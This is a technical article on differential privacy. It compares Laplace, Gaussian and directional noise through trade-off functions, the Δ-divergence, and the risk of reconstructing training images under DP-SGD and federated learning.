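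The Laplace mechanism's Bayes error is e^(−1/2) · √(λ(1 − λ)) for priors λ between 26.9% and 73.1%. Outside that range, no output can change the attacker's best guess, so his error is the smaller of λ and 1 − λ. The Gaussian mechanism has the higher Bayes error, and so protects better, only for priors between about 42% and 58%.

Because the privacy curves cross, neither mechanism is more private against every attacker. Processing the noisy count from either mechanism cannot reproduce the other. Scoring each mechanism with a single number will always rank them, but that ranking can hold only for some attackers.

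Many privacy analyses use Rényi divergences, which measure the distance between the two output distributions and come in infinitely many orders. These divergences can all rank one mechanism as more private than another even when the mechanisms' privacy curves cross. In Su's comparison of Gaussian noise and randomised response, every Rényi divergence of order above 1 makes the Gaussian mechanism look less private, yet an attacker with even prior odds does better against randomised response. With σ = 1 and ε = 1, for instance, the membership advantage is 0.38 against the Gaussian mechanism and 0.46 against randomised response. *Laplace Transform Interpretation of Differential Privacy* (2024) plots another pair that Rényi divergences rank even though the privacy profiles cross.

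### The Δ-divergence as a measure of regret

When neither mechanism dominates, a data holder can ask how much he might regret each choice. Kaissis and colleagues define the Δ-divergence from A to B as the smallest κ for which shifting A's trade-off function left and down by κ puts it on or below B's. They prove that this equals the largest difference between the Bayes errors:

Δ(A‖B) = the maximum over λ of R_A(λ) − R_B(λ).

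It is the most that choosing B instead of A can lower an attacker's probability of error, whatever the attacker's prior. A value of zero means that A dominates B, so choosing B never lowers the attacker's error. The largest possible value is 0.5, which occurs when B reveals everything and A reveals nothing.

Kaissis and colleagues obtain a maximum regret of 0.005 for choosing Laplace noise instead of Gaussian, and 0.034 for choosing Gaussian instead of Laplace. The first occurs when the attacker has even prior odds, with an error of 0.3033 against the Laplace mechanism and 0.3085 against the Gaussian. The second occurs at a prior of 26.9%, where the Laplace mechanism's output stops helping the attacker. His error is then 0.269 against the Laplace mechanism and 0.235 against the Gaussian. A data holder who wants to minimise the worst regret should therefore choose Laplace noise. Comparing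 epsilons leads to the same choice, but the regret is at most 3.4 percentage points, less than the gap between ε = 1 and ε = 4.4 would suggest.

The Δ-divergence also misleads, because it measures differences in overall error and gives little weight to rare successes. An attacker with a prior of 10% has an error of 10% against Laplace noise and about 9.9% against Gaussian noise, yet he can make far more reliable accusations against the Gaussian mechanism.

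De Fondeville gives a cautionary example of a mechanism that publishes either a fixed constant or one record chosen at random from the dataset. With 1,000 records and a 63% chance of publishing one, each person's record has a 0.06% chance of being published. By the formula above, the regret of choosing this mechanism over the Laplace mechanism is about 0.0002, while the regret of the opposite choice is about 0.2. The Δ-divergence would thus strongly favour a mechanism that usually exposes somebody completely. Kaissis and colleagues exclude such mechanisms from their analysis by assuming that no output can rule out either dataset. De Fondeville advises against using them for releases to untrusted recipients.

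Kaissis and colleagues also let the data holder weight each prior by how likely he thinks it is. The weights can change which mechanism has the smaller regret, so the result then depends on his assumptions about the attacker.

### When the order by epsilon is correct

The trade-off functions of two Gaussian mechanisms never cross. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 3 to a count released with σ = 1 gives the same distribution as releasing the count with σ = 2, so an attacker can do at least as well against the less noisy release. A Gaussian mechanism's trade-off function depends only on μ, and a larger μ lowers it at every false positive rate strictly between 0 and 1.

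A larger μ also raises δ at every ε, so when two Gaussian mechanisms are compared at the same δ, the one with the smaller ε is more private against every attacker. At δ = 10⁻⁵, for example, σ = 1 gives an ε of about 4.4 and σ = 2 gives about 2.0. The error of an attacker with even prior odds rises from 31% at σ = 1 to 40% at σ = 2, and no other attacker does better at σ = 2 than at σ = 1.

Two epsilons are comparable only if they use the same definition of neighbouring datasets. Suppose a mechanism adds Gaussian noise with σ = 2 to a sum of values between −1 and 1. Its ε is about 2.0 if neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one person, which changes the sum by at most 1, but about 4.4 if they differ by replacing one person with another, which can change the sum by 2.

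The privacy curves of two Laplace mechanisms don't cross either. Dong and colleagues give a formula for the trade-off function of any noise whose density has a concave logarithm, a class that includes both Laplace and Gaussian noise. The formula implies that within any one of these families, adding more noise gives better protection against every attacker. Crossings arise when a comparison mixes families, or when the mechanisms do more than add noise, as in DP-SGD, which also samples records at random.

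### How repeated releases create a ranking

Releasing more than one noisy result can remove a crossing. Suppose the hospital releases the count twice, with fresh noise each time. An attacker with even prior odds now errs 27.6% of the time against Laplace noise and 24.0% against Gaussian noise, which reverses the small advantage the Gaussian mechanism had for a single release. The Gaussian mechanism's δ is now higher at every ε, so it is less private against every attacker. Epsilon ranks the two mechanisms correctly here, since the two Laplace releases have a total ε of 2 with δ = 0, while the two Gaussian releases have a total ε of about 6.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

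A more general result explains why rankings tend to emerge. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The losses of independent releases add up, and a sum of many small independent terms is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. Dong and colleagues prove a version of this theorem for trade-off functions, showing that a long series of releases, each revealing very little, behaves almost like a single Gaussian mechanism. The trade-off curves of Gaussian mechanisms never cross, so two such series should become easier to rank as they grow longer.

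The Gaussian approximation can be good after only a few steps. Dong and colleagues combine ten uses of randomised response, each with an ε of about 0.32, and find that the resulting trade-off function differs from the Gaussian one with μ = 1 by less than 0.013 at every point. *A Central Limit Theorem for Differentially Private Query Answering* (2021) finds similar behaviour in a single release whose answer has many components. In such releases, many kinds of noise give almost the same protection as Gaussian noise, and Gaussian noise gives the best accuracy for a given level of privacy among the kinds the theorem covers.

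When a mechanism runs N times, its equivalent Gaussian μ is approximately 2η√N, where η is the mean privacy loss divided by its standard deviation. Kaissis and colleagues show that when two mechanisms run equally often, the one with the larger η tends to become less private. Since η is 0.5 for the Gaussian mechanism with σ = 1 and about 0.45 for the Laplace mechanism with b = 1, the Gaussian mechanism tends to become the less private of the two, which is consistent with their order after two releases.

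If the noise per release stays fixed, μ grows with √N and protection disappears. After 100 releases of the hospital's count, an attacker with even prior odds would guess wrong less than once in 20,000 attempts against either mechanism, so it would hardly matter which one protects better. The limit theorem is useful only when each release becomes more private as the number of releases grows, so that the total privacy loss stays bounded.

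For a finite number of steps N, Kaissis and colleagues prove only approximate dominance, with an upper bound on the Δ-divergence that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For the Laplace and Gaussian pair, the bound is about 1.6/√N. At N = 100 this is 0.16, which is uninformative because it is far larger than either mechanism's remaining Bayes error. The bound can be much more useful for long series of very private steps. In one of their tests, with two training runs of over a million steps each, the bound was below 0.001 and the computed divergence was 0.0008.

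They also make the stronger claim that exact dominance must appear after enough steps if the two limiting Gaussian curves differ. Their proof relies on the composed curves converging uniformly to those limits. But all these curves meet at false positive rates of 0 and 1, so near the ends the gap between the limits is smaller than any fixed approximation error.

A counterexample shows that the gap in the proof matters. It compares N Laplace releases with b = √N/1.1 to N Gaussian releases with σ = √N, and their privacy curves cross however large N is. As N grows, the Laplace series approaches μ = 1.1, while the Gaussian series has μ = 1 throughout, which suggests that the Laplace series will eventually be less private against every attacker. For any finite N, however, the Laplace series satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 1.1√N, which caps the ratio of true to false positives. The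 Gaussian series has no such cap, so it is easier to attack at low enough false positive rates.

The Gaussian limit also fails if each step has a small chance of revealing everything. If each of ten thousand steps has a one-in-a-million chance of full disclosure, the total chance is about 1%, and further averaging does not remove it. Dong and colleagues handle this case with a limiting curve that combines a Gaussian part with a separate part for full disclosure. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) searches more widely for non-Gaussian limiting curves.

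## Training runs with the same epsilon and delta but different reconstruction risk

Privacy curves can also cross when developers use one algorithm with different settings. DP-SGD, the usual algorithm for training a neural network with differential privacy, has several settings that can offset one another, so many combinations satisfy the same (ε, δ) pair. Some of these combinations can give an attacker a much higher chance of recovering a training record than others do.

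### How DP-SGD works

Developers usually train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of training examples and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient is a list of numbers that shows how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its error on that example, and it can reveal a great deal about the example. DP-SGD limits the size of each gradient and adds noise to their sum. Each step has four parts:

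1. Include each record in the batch independently with probability q, the sampling rate.
2. Compute the gradient of each included record and, if its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. Here σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Update the model with the noisy sum.

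The algorithm repeats this for T steps. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives a rough formula for the resulting ε, ε ≈ q√(T·log(1/δ))/σ. A developer who doubles the sampling rate q can keep ε about the same by doubling the noise multiplier σ. Running four times as many steps also requires about twice the noise. In practice, developers use more precise numerical methods to find the noise multiplier that meets their chosen ε and δ.

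Developers have ordinary reasons to change the sampling rate and the noise together. Kaissis and colleagues, for example, describe a developer who raises the sampling rate to use all the memory on a graphics processor, then increases the noise to keep the same (ε, δ).

When q is 1, every record is used in every step, and DP-SGD is a Gaussian mechanism with μ = √T/σ. A hundred steps with a noise multiplier of 10 give μ = 1, the same protection as one release of the hospital's count with σ = 1. When q is smaller, the attacker doesn't know which steps used the target's record, and the trade-off function has a different shape.

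### Reconstruction robustness

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes introduced reconstruction robustness (ReRo) in 2022 to bound the success of reconstruction attacks. The definition needs a prior for the target record and a way to measure the error of a guess. A mechanism is (η, γ)-ReRo if no attacker who knows all the other records can guess the target to within error η with probability greater than γ.

The baseline, κ, is the attacker's highest probability of success with one guess based on the prior alone. If the target is one of n equally likely candidates, κ is 1/n. Under ε-DP, the attacker's probability of success is at most κe^ε, as described earlier. *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) extends this bound to (ε, δ)-DP, where it becomes κe^ε + δ.

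They also prove a tighter bound, 1 − f(κ), where f is the mechanism's trade-off function. The proof turns any reconstruction attack into a membership test. If training ran without the target, the output contains no information about the target, so the attacker's guess is right with probability at most κ. A test that declares the target present whenever the guess is right therefore has a false positive rate of at most κ. Its true positive rate is the attacker's success rate when the target was in the training data, and the trade-off function caps this at 1 − f(κ).

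As an example, take Gaussian noise with μ = 1 and ten equally likely candidates, so that κ = 0.1. The bound is

1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − 1) = 1 − Φ(0.28) ≈ 39%.

With a hundred candidates, the bound is 9.2%.

Other bounds for the same mechanism are looser. Balle and colleagues' original Rényi-based bound for DP-SGD gives 52% for ten candidates. The pair that a developer would probably report, ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, gives no limit, because 0.1 · e^4.4 is about 8, which exceeds 1. The pair ε ≈ 0.78 at δ ≈ 0.17 gives the right answer, since 0.1 · e^0.78 + 0.17 is 39%. No developer would report a δ that large, but the success of the attack on ten candidates depends on this part of the privacy profile.

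### An attack that nearly reaches the bound

Hayes and colleagues proved an equivalent form of the tighter bound for DP-SGD and looked for an attack that reached it. Their attacker knows every training record except the target, sees the noisy gradient from every step, and has a list of candidates, usually ten, that includes the target. These assumptions favor the attacker, but they match the ones behind DP-SGD's guarantee, and a limit on this attacker also applies to weaker ones.

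The attacker first subtracts the gradients of the records he knows. If the target took part in a step, the remainder is its clipped gradient plus noise. He then computes the gradient each candidate would have produced and takes its dot product with the remainder. This score tends to be large for the true candidate and close to zero for a candidate whose gradient points in an unrelated direction. He adds up each candidate's scores over all the steps and chooses the candidate with the highest total.

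At μ = 1, the true candidate's total is normally distributed, with a mean one standard deviation above the others'. If all ten gradients are at right angles to one another, the true candidate's total is the highest about 34% of the time, compared with the upper bound of 39%.

Hayes and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They trained the last layer of a large image classifier on 500 photographs, using every record in each of 100 steps, and ran the attack 10,000 times for each setting. For ten candidates and δ = 10⁻⁵, the closed formula gives a bound of 16% at ε = 1, 76% at ε = 10 and almost 100% at ε = 100. The measured success rates were very close to these bounds. The older bound was uninformative at ε = 10 and ε = 100.

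Most of the other tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The attack stayed close to the bound for lists of up to about a thousand candidates when ε was below 10, but the gap widened for longer lists and larger values of ε. Making the model a hundred times larger hardly changed the results.

The attacker used its knowledge of the other records to subtract their gradients. Without this step, it did only somewhat worse with four other records, but no better than chance with 128. The bound is thus nearly tight for the attacker that differential privacy assumes, but an outsider who knows little about the rest of the data may do far worse.

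The clipping limit C also affects reconstruction risk. With C = 0.1, DP-SGD clipped every gradient and the attack matched the bound. With C = 1, many gradients were shorter than the limit, so the noise was larger relative to those records' influence and the attack succeeded less often. Hayes and colleagues believe this reflects better protection for those records, not a weakness in the attack.

### Equal privacy parameters and unequal success

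To test whether ε and δ determine the risk of reconstruction, Hayes and colleagues trained models on MNIST for 100 steps at sampling rates from 1% to 99%. They adjusted the noise so that every run satisfied (4, 10⁻⁵)-DP. The attacker again had ten candidates, but used a version of the attack that counts only each candidate's highest scores, because the target is included in only some of the steps.

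At a sampling rate of 1%, the upper bound on the attacker's success was about 20%, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. At 99%, the bound was about 35%, and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time. The developer could report the same ε and δ for both runs, although the attack succeeded more than twice as often in the second. Tests with 2 and 100 candidates and with other values of ε showed the same pattern, with the largest differences at larger ε.

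The difference comes from how often training uses the target's record. With a sampling rate of 1% and 100 steps, the record is used once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it is never used. If it is used once, the attacker still has to pick out that step among 100 noisy ones. But the noise multiplier is only about 0.6, so a single step can occasionally be very revealing. When every step uses the record, meeting the same (ε, δ) requires a noise multiplier of about 11. Each step reveals very little, but the attacker can combine the evidence from all 100 steps.

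Matching the two runs at (4, 10⁻⁵) mainly equalises their rarest and most revealing outputs. At ε = 4, δ depends on outputs that are more than e⁴ ≈ 55 times as probable with the target as without it. Only the trade-off function at a false positive rate of 10% limits the success of an attacker who must choose among ten candidates, so he relies on much weaker and more common evidence. At that rate, the run with frequent sampling is less private.

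The order reverses on the other side of the calibration point. At ε = 8, the run with the low sampling rate has a δ several orders of magnitude larger than the other run's, because one step with little noise can sometimes reveal the target. So neither run is more private against every attacker. In this example the reversal matters little in practice, because both values of δ are far below one in a billion.

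The gap can also disappear in longer runs. In their 2023 paper, Kaissis and colleagues note that Hayes and colleagues used only 100 steps to limit the computation needed for the bound, and repeat the comparison with 10,000 steps and sampling rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, again at (4, 10⁻⁵). The three trade-off functions coincided, as the central limit theorem predicts when every record takes part in many noisy steps. The ten-candidate bound is about 36% for all three runs. The Gaussian approximation may still be poor in a long run with very rare sampling and little noise.

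### How much the choice of settings can matter

Kaissis and colleagues (2024) measured such differences with the Δ-divergence, the largest possible drop in an attacker's probability of error. They report three experiments, and the largest figures do not come from the re-analysis of published training runs.

Kaissis and colleagues re-analysed a 2022 study by De and colleagues, who trained seven CIFAR-10 classifiers at (8, 10⁻⁵) with the same sampling rate but different noise multipliers and numbers of steps. De and colleagues found that a noise multiplier of 3 gave the best accuracy. Kaissis and colleagues compared the runs with a baseline that used a multiplier of 2 and had a validation accuracy of 72.6%. The Δ-divergence from this baseline rose steadily with the noise multiplier, because runs with more noise per step also had more steps. A multiplier of 3 was therefore a compromise between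 accuracy and protection, and multipliers above 3 gave less of both.

The second experiment, also at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, varied the settings much more widely. The baseline had a sampling rate of 1%, 500 steps and a noise multiplier of 0.54. The alternatives had sampling rates of 4% to 90%, between 534 and 1,500 steps, and noise multipliers of up to 21. The Δ-divergence reached about 0.12, so for some prior the attacker's probability of error was about 12 percentage points lower than under the baseline. Changing the sampling rate had a larger effect than changing the number of steps. Kaissis and colleagues warn that vulnerability increased most with high sampling rates and many steps, which developers of large models often prefer because they improve accuracy.

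For the third experiment, they returned to Hayes and colleagues' runs at (4, 10⁻⁵). The bound on reconstruction rose almost linearly with the Δ-divergence from the run with the lowest sampling rate. They say a Δ-divergence of 0.12 corresponds to a "15%" increase in vulnerability. This must mean percentage points, because the bound rises from about 20% to about 35%, a relative increase of about 75%.

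These figures depend heavily on the settings. Long runs with the same (ε, δ), such as the million-step runs mentioned earlier, can have nearly the same reconstruction risk, but the risk can differ greatly between short runs.

### Whether a very large epsilon still protects images

The matching attack needs a list of candidates. An attacker without one has to construct the image, which can be much harder. Some researchers argue that developers who worry about reconstruction but not about membership could safely use values of ε far above the usual range.

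Hayes and colleagues provide some support for this view. They tested an attack that starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until its gradients match the noisy ones from training. The attacker still knows all the other records and sees every gradient. The attack began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. An older attack that uses only the finished model did much worse, even though it requires training 40,000 additional models to learn how a model's parameters reflect its training data.

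In the same experiments, reconstruction success also depends heavily on the attacker's prior. At ε = 100 on CIFAR-10, an attacker with ten candidate photographs almost always identifies the right one, while an attacker without candidates cannot produce a recognisable copy.

The difference arises because an image has many pixels. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 photograph, which is a list of 3,072 numbers with a length of about 27 when treated as a vector. Clipping shrinks this length to 1. At μ = 30, which corresponds to an ε of nearly 600 for a single release, restoring the original brightness leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.91 in every colour value. The values range only from 0 to 1, so each one is mostly noise. An attacker who compares the whole image with a short list of candidates can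 combine the weak evidence from all 3,072 values and will almost always choose correctly.

### The medical imaging study

*Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for very large privacy budgets. The researchers trained models on RadImageNet, which has more than a million scans; HAM10000, which has about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions; and MSD Liver, which has 131 CT scans.

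Ziller and colleagues considered three attackers. The worst-case attacker has the target image and needs only to match it to the training output. The relaxed attacker does not have the image, but has an algorithm that produces either a perfect reconstruction or a failure, and must decide which it has produced. The researchers calculated upper bounds on the success of these two attackers. The third, which they call realistic, is a malicious server in federated learning that knows nothing about the content of the images but can choose the model's architecture and training settings. They measured this attacker's success by experiment.

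The server can choose a model whose gradient is an exact copy of the input image. Without noise, the attack recovered essentially every image. Ziller and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any reconstruction was more than 80% structurally similar to the original, where identical images score 100%. The table gives some of their results at δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷. The model scores are a correlation measure for the first two datasets and the overlap between predicted and actual liver tissue for the third.

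| Dataset | ε | Worst-case bound | Relaxed bound | Realistic attack | Model score | Score without DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 32 | 13% | 4.0% | 0% | 70.0% | 71.8% |
| RadImageNet | 10¹² | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70.8% | 71.8% |
| HAM10000 | 20 | 22% | 0.8% | 0% | 42.8% | 51.7% |
| HAM10000 | 10⁹ | 100% | 100% | 0% | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| MSD Liver | 20 | 74% | 27% | 0% | 79.1% | 91.6% |
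| MSD Liver | 10⁹ | 100% | 100% | 0% | 91.2% | 91.6% |

Raising ε improved the models substantially, especially on the small datasets. For liver tumours, the overlap score was 5.6% at ε = 20, too low to be useful, and 29.7% at ε = 10⁹, about the same as without differential privacy. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent, since even a tiny amount of noise stopped their attack with almost no loss in model performance.

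An earlier version of the study, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues' *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), shows that the server's control over training mattered to the attack. When the server had to use the real batch size of 3,328 on RadImageNet, it recovered fewer than 5% of the images even without noise. Protection eventually failed as ε rose. On MSD Liver at ε = 10¹⁵, 39% of the images had a reconstruction with at least 90% structural similarity.

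The 0% figures come from one attack that uses no knowledge of what medical images look like. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks could come closer to the upper bounds, and they warn against treating the results as permission to use arbitrarily large privacy budgets. At ε = 10⁹, differential privacy gives no meaningful guarantee against such attacks. The argument for still using it is that the alternative is often to add no noise.

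### Attacks that know what images look like

Schwethelm and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the medical study, tested a similar attacker with better prior knowledge. He again controls the model and receives a noisy copy of the target image. He then removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. The generator was trained on many images similar to the target, but not on the target itself.

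They ran the attack on 5,000 test images from each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ (celebrity portraits), and ImageNet (varied photographs). They report privacy as the clipping limit divided by the noise multiplier. When the clipping limit is 1, this ratio equals the μ of a Gaussian mechanism for one step.

When μ was 5 or less, the reconstructions were no more similar to the originals than unrelated test images were. Around μ = 20, they differed from the originals in detail but often shared features such as the type of object, the main colours or a person's gender. Above that, they became more accurate as μ increased. For a single release at δ = 10⁻⁵, μ = 5 corresponds to an ε of about 33 and μ = 20 to about 280.

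The generator always produces a plausible picture, even when the noisy copy contains almost no information, so the attacker needs to know which details to trust. Schwethelm and colleagues suggest generating several pictures from the same noisy copy and trusting the features they share. In one example, hair colour remained consistent down to μ = 20, and an attacker could infer gender down to μ = 5. The average similarity among five such pictures was a good estimate of how closely they resembled the original.

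A less suitable prior weakened the attack. A generator trained on ImageNet did worse on portraits, and worse still on chest X-rays, although it reconstructed both reasonably well when the noise was low. Hospitals may benefit if attackers cannot obtain similar scans, but large public collections of medical images exist, including the X-rays used in this test.

These results cast doubt on the 0% figures in the medical study. The noise multipliers in its attacks at the largest budgets were 0.054 for RadImageNet, 0.02 for HAM10000 and 0.0054 for MSD Liver. With a clipping limit of 1, these correspond to μ of about 19, 50 and 185 per step. Schwethelm and colleagues' attack recovered recognisable features at comparable or lower values of μ, though on different kinds of images. The very large values of ε come partly from adding up the privacy loss over many steps, so they are a poor measure of how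 noisy each copy is.

The attack still requires unusual access, because the server has to control the model and the training objective. Schwethelm and colleagues note that simple checks by the participants are often enough to prevent this. Their thresholds therefore apply to a powerful attacker with current tools, and don't set an upper bound on what a better image generator could recover.

### How the safe budget depends on the data

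Two papers from 2026 give this dispute a firmer theoretical basis. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) examines how large a privacy budget can be before accurate reconstruction becomes possible. It measures privacy with ρ, which bounds the Rényi divergences between the output distributions and equals μ²/2 for a Gaussian mechanism.

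They prove that when the target is a list of d numbers with enough independent variation, no attack on any mechanism can reconstruct it accurately if ρ is much smaller than d. This is because the output can carry at most ρ units of information about the target, while describing d unpredictable numbers accurately takes an amount of information proportional to d. If the numbers are independent normal variables with mean zero, the attacker's mean squared error is at least e^(−2ρ/d) times the error from guessing zero for all of them. This factor is 82% at ρ = d/10 and 14% at ρ = d.

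They also show that the limit is roughly the right size by giving an attack on linear regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. The data holder fits the model exactly and then adds Gaussian noise to its parameters. At the exact solution, the gradients of all the records and a known penalty term add up to zero. An attacker who knows every other record can therefore calculate the target's gradient, which points in the direction of the target. The noise makes the result inexact, but under typical settings the attack succeeds when ρ is much larger than d. It recovers the target up to its sign and scale, so with an image, the attacker may have to choose between a picture and its negative.

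The theory fits the thresholds that Hayes and colleagues found. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. By a standard conversion, setting ρ to these numbers gives an ε of at most about 970 for MNIST and 3,400 for CIFAR-10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Hayes and colleagues' attack began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The agreement is only suggestive, because the theory's attack applies to linear regression.

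But the number of pixels can greatly overstate the safe budget. If all the data lie in a subspace with s dimensions and the attacker knows this subspace, the transition occurs when ρ is around s instead of d. Real images are full of regularities, so their effective dimension is much lower than their pixel count. This helps explain why a diffusion model is so useful to an attacker. Schwethelm and colleagues' attack recovered general features at μ = 20, which corresponds to ρ = 200, even though their larger images contain almost 200,000 colour values.

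Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, account for such regularities directly. They assume an attacker who knows all the other records, sees the model after every training step and knows the exact distribution of the images. They use only the sampling rates and noise multipliers to calculate how much information training can reveal about one record, and they use sample images to estimate how unpredictable the data are. Together, these two quantities give a lower bound on the average error of any reconstruction attack, relative to the error of the best guess without the trained model.

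The bound remained informative above ε = 10 on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. This gives supporters of larger budgets a guarantee against attackers with excellent prior knowledge, which the medical study lacked. The guarantee does not extend to arbitrarily large budgets, and it concerns the average error over all images, so some images may be easier to recover. An attacker could also recover one sensitive detail while getting most of the picture wrong. Bourne and Allison's method lets the analyst measure error on a chosen part or feature of the image instead, but each choice requires a new estimate of how unpredictable that part or feature is.

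Hayes and colleagues give the example of a four-digit number plate in a photograph of a car. The attacker only has to identify the right one of 10,000 combinations, not reconstruct the whole picture. If the attacker already knows everything else in the photograph, the ReRo upper bound on the chance of success is about 4% at μ = 2, or ε = 10. At μ = 5, where Schwethelm and colleagues' reconstructions bore no relation to the originals, the bound is 90%. Photographs that differ only in a few digits probably have similar gradients, which would keep a real attack's success rate below this bound. Even so, noise that prevents an attacker from recovering the picture may not protect the number plate.

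## Gaussian and directional noise against image reconstruction from gradients

The training runs in the previous section all used Gaussian noise. Other kinds of noise can satisfy the same (ε, δ) pair, but an attacker may find it much harder to recover images from gradients with one kind of noise than with another. In 2024, Biswas and colleagues argued against the standard practice of judging mechanisms by "comparing their epsilons" when the threat is reconstruction. In 2025, Biswas and colleagues tested the practice with two mechanisms, one that adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of a gradient and one that changes only the gradient's direction.

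### How a server inverts a gradient

In federated learning, each participant computes a gradient on a batch of its own records and sends it to a server, which updates the shared model. Biswas and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the procedure but tries to learn about the records. This server is a weaker attacker than the malicious one in the medical imaging study, which could choose the model.

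The server has the model and the gradient but not the images used to compute it. Deep Leakage from Gradients, a 2019 attack, uses the gradient-matching approach described earlier. It adjusts a made-up image and label to bring their gradient closer to the one the participant sent.

A later attack, Inverting Gradients, compares the directions of the two gradients instead. It maximises their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Directional Noise to Deep Learning*, explain that trained networks produce short gradients, so comparing angles should be more reliable than using a measure that depends on length. The paper that introduced the attack also proves that a gradient from a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, can determine the input uniquely.

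### Metric privacy and directional noise

Ordinary differential privacy applies the same limit, e^ε, to every pair of neighbouring datasets. Metric privacy lets the limit depend on how far apart two inputs are. For a distance d, it requires

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E].

Metric differential privacy was first applied to location data. Suppose an app adds noise to a user's position with ε = 0.5 per kilometre. The probabilities of any output can then differ by a factor of up to about 1.1 for two houses 200 metres apart, and up to about 148 for two places 10 kilometres apart. The app therefore hides the user's address but may reveal which part of the city she is in.

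This ε has a unit, so measuring in metres would change it from 0.5 to 0.0005 without changing the mechanism. Comparing it directly with an ordinary ε therefore makes no sense. Biswas and colleagues note that a metric-privacy ε in the hundreds can still offer good protection.

The directional mechanism uses the von Mises-Fisher (VMF) distribution, which describes random directions clustered around a central one. The mechanism first rescales the gradient to a vector x of length 1. It then draws a new vector y, also of length 1, with probability density proportional to e^(κ·x·y), where x·y is the cosine of the angle between the two. A larger concentration κ means less noise.

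Faustini and colleagues introduced this mechanism to neural network training. They reasoned that training depends mainly on the direction of the gradient, so noise that favours nearby directions should harm training less. Others have since applied VMF noise to language models, as in *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models* (2025). *Gradient Mirage* (2026) uses it in split learning, where a client and a server each hold part of the model.

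For two input directions x and x′, the density of an output can differ by a factor of at most e^(κ·d), where d is the straight-line distance between x and x′. In this bound, κ takes the place of ε. The distance is at most 2, for opposite directions, so the mechanism also satisfies ordinary ε-DP with ε = 2κ. At κ = 75 this gives ε = 150, which appears to offer no protection.

But the ratio is that large only for an output that points exactly along x, which almost never happens when the gradient has thousands of coordinates. With p coordinates and κ much smaller than p, the cosine between input and output averages about κ/p, with a standard deviation of about 1/√p. For 13,700 coordinates and κ = 75, the average is 0.0055 and the standard deviation is 0.0085. A typical output is nearly at a right angle to the true gradient, because a high-dimensional space has far more directions nearly at right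 angles to x than close to it.

### Converting directional noise to ε and δ

To put both mechanisms on one scale, Biswas and colleagues used Rényi differential privacy, which bounds the Rényi divergence between a mechanism's output distributions P and Q on neighbouring inputs. The divergence of order α is

D_α(P‖Q) = log(E_Q[(P/Q)^α]) / (α − 1).

Higher orders give more weight to rare outputs with large probability ratios. The conversion has four steps:

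1. Find the largest divergence that one record could cause. For VMF noise, the divergence grows with the angle between the two inputs, so the worst case is a pair of opposite directions.
2. Reduce the result to account for random sampling, since each batch contains only a small fraction of the records.
3. Multiply by the number of times the mechanism runs.
4. Convert the total divergence τ to an ε at the chosen δ, using the order α that gives the smallest value of ε = τ + [α·log(1 − 1/α) − log((α − 1)δ)]/(α − 1).

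For small κ, Biswas and colleagues sometimes got a lower ε by converting to (ε, δ) first and then accounting for sampling and repetition.

The exact divergence in the first step involves Bessel functions, but when κ is much smaller than p it is close to 2ακ²/p. This is also the divergence of a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 2κ/√p. Reversing the input moves the average cosine from κ/p to −κ/p, a shift of 2κ/√p standard deviations. At κ = 75 and p = 13,700, μ is about 1.28, so an attacker has a reasonable but far from certain chance of distinguishing two opposite gradients.

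Biswas and colleagues also proved that, for a given κ, the divergence is smallest when the mechanism treats the gradients of all the network's layers as one long vector, so they chose a network small enough for this to be practical.

### The experiment

The network had 13,700 parameters in three fully connected layers. Biswas and colleagues trained it separately on 60,000 images from MNIST and 60,000 from Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. They cut or shrank the images from 28×28 to 16×16 pixels. Training lasted three epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 128 images, with δ = 1/60,000. They chose values of κ for the VMF noise and matched each with a Gaussian noise multiplier σ that had the same calculated ε. ε ranged from 0.49 (κ = 75, σ = 1.23) to 173 (κ = 500, σ = 0.174).

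They then ran the Inverting Gradients attack for 10,000 iterations on gradients from batches of 128 images. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructions and the trained classifier's accuracy on new images. A larger error means better protection, but errors are comparable only within one dataset.

| Dataset | ε | Gaussian error | VMF error | Gaussian accuracy | VMF accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
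| MNIST | 0.49 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 86.56% | 32.97% |
| MNIST | 112 | 2.89 | 4.34 | 91.59% | 75.35% |
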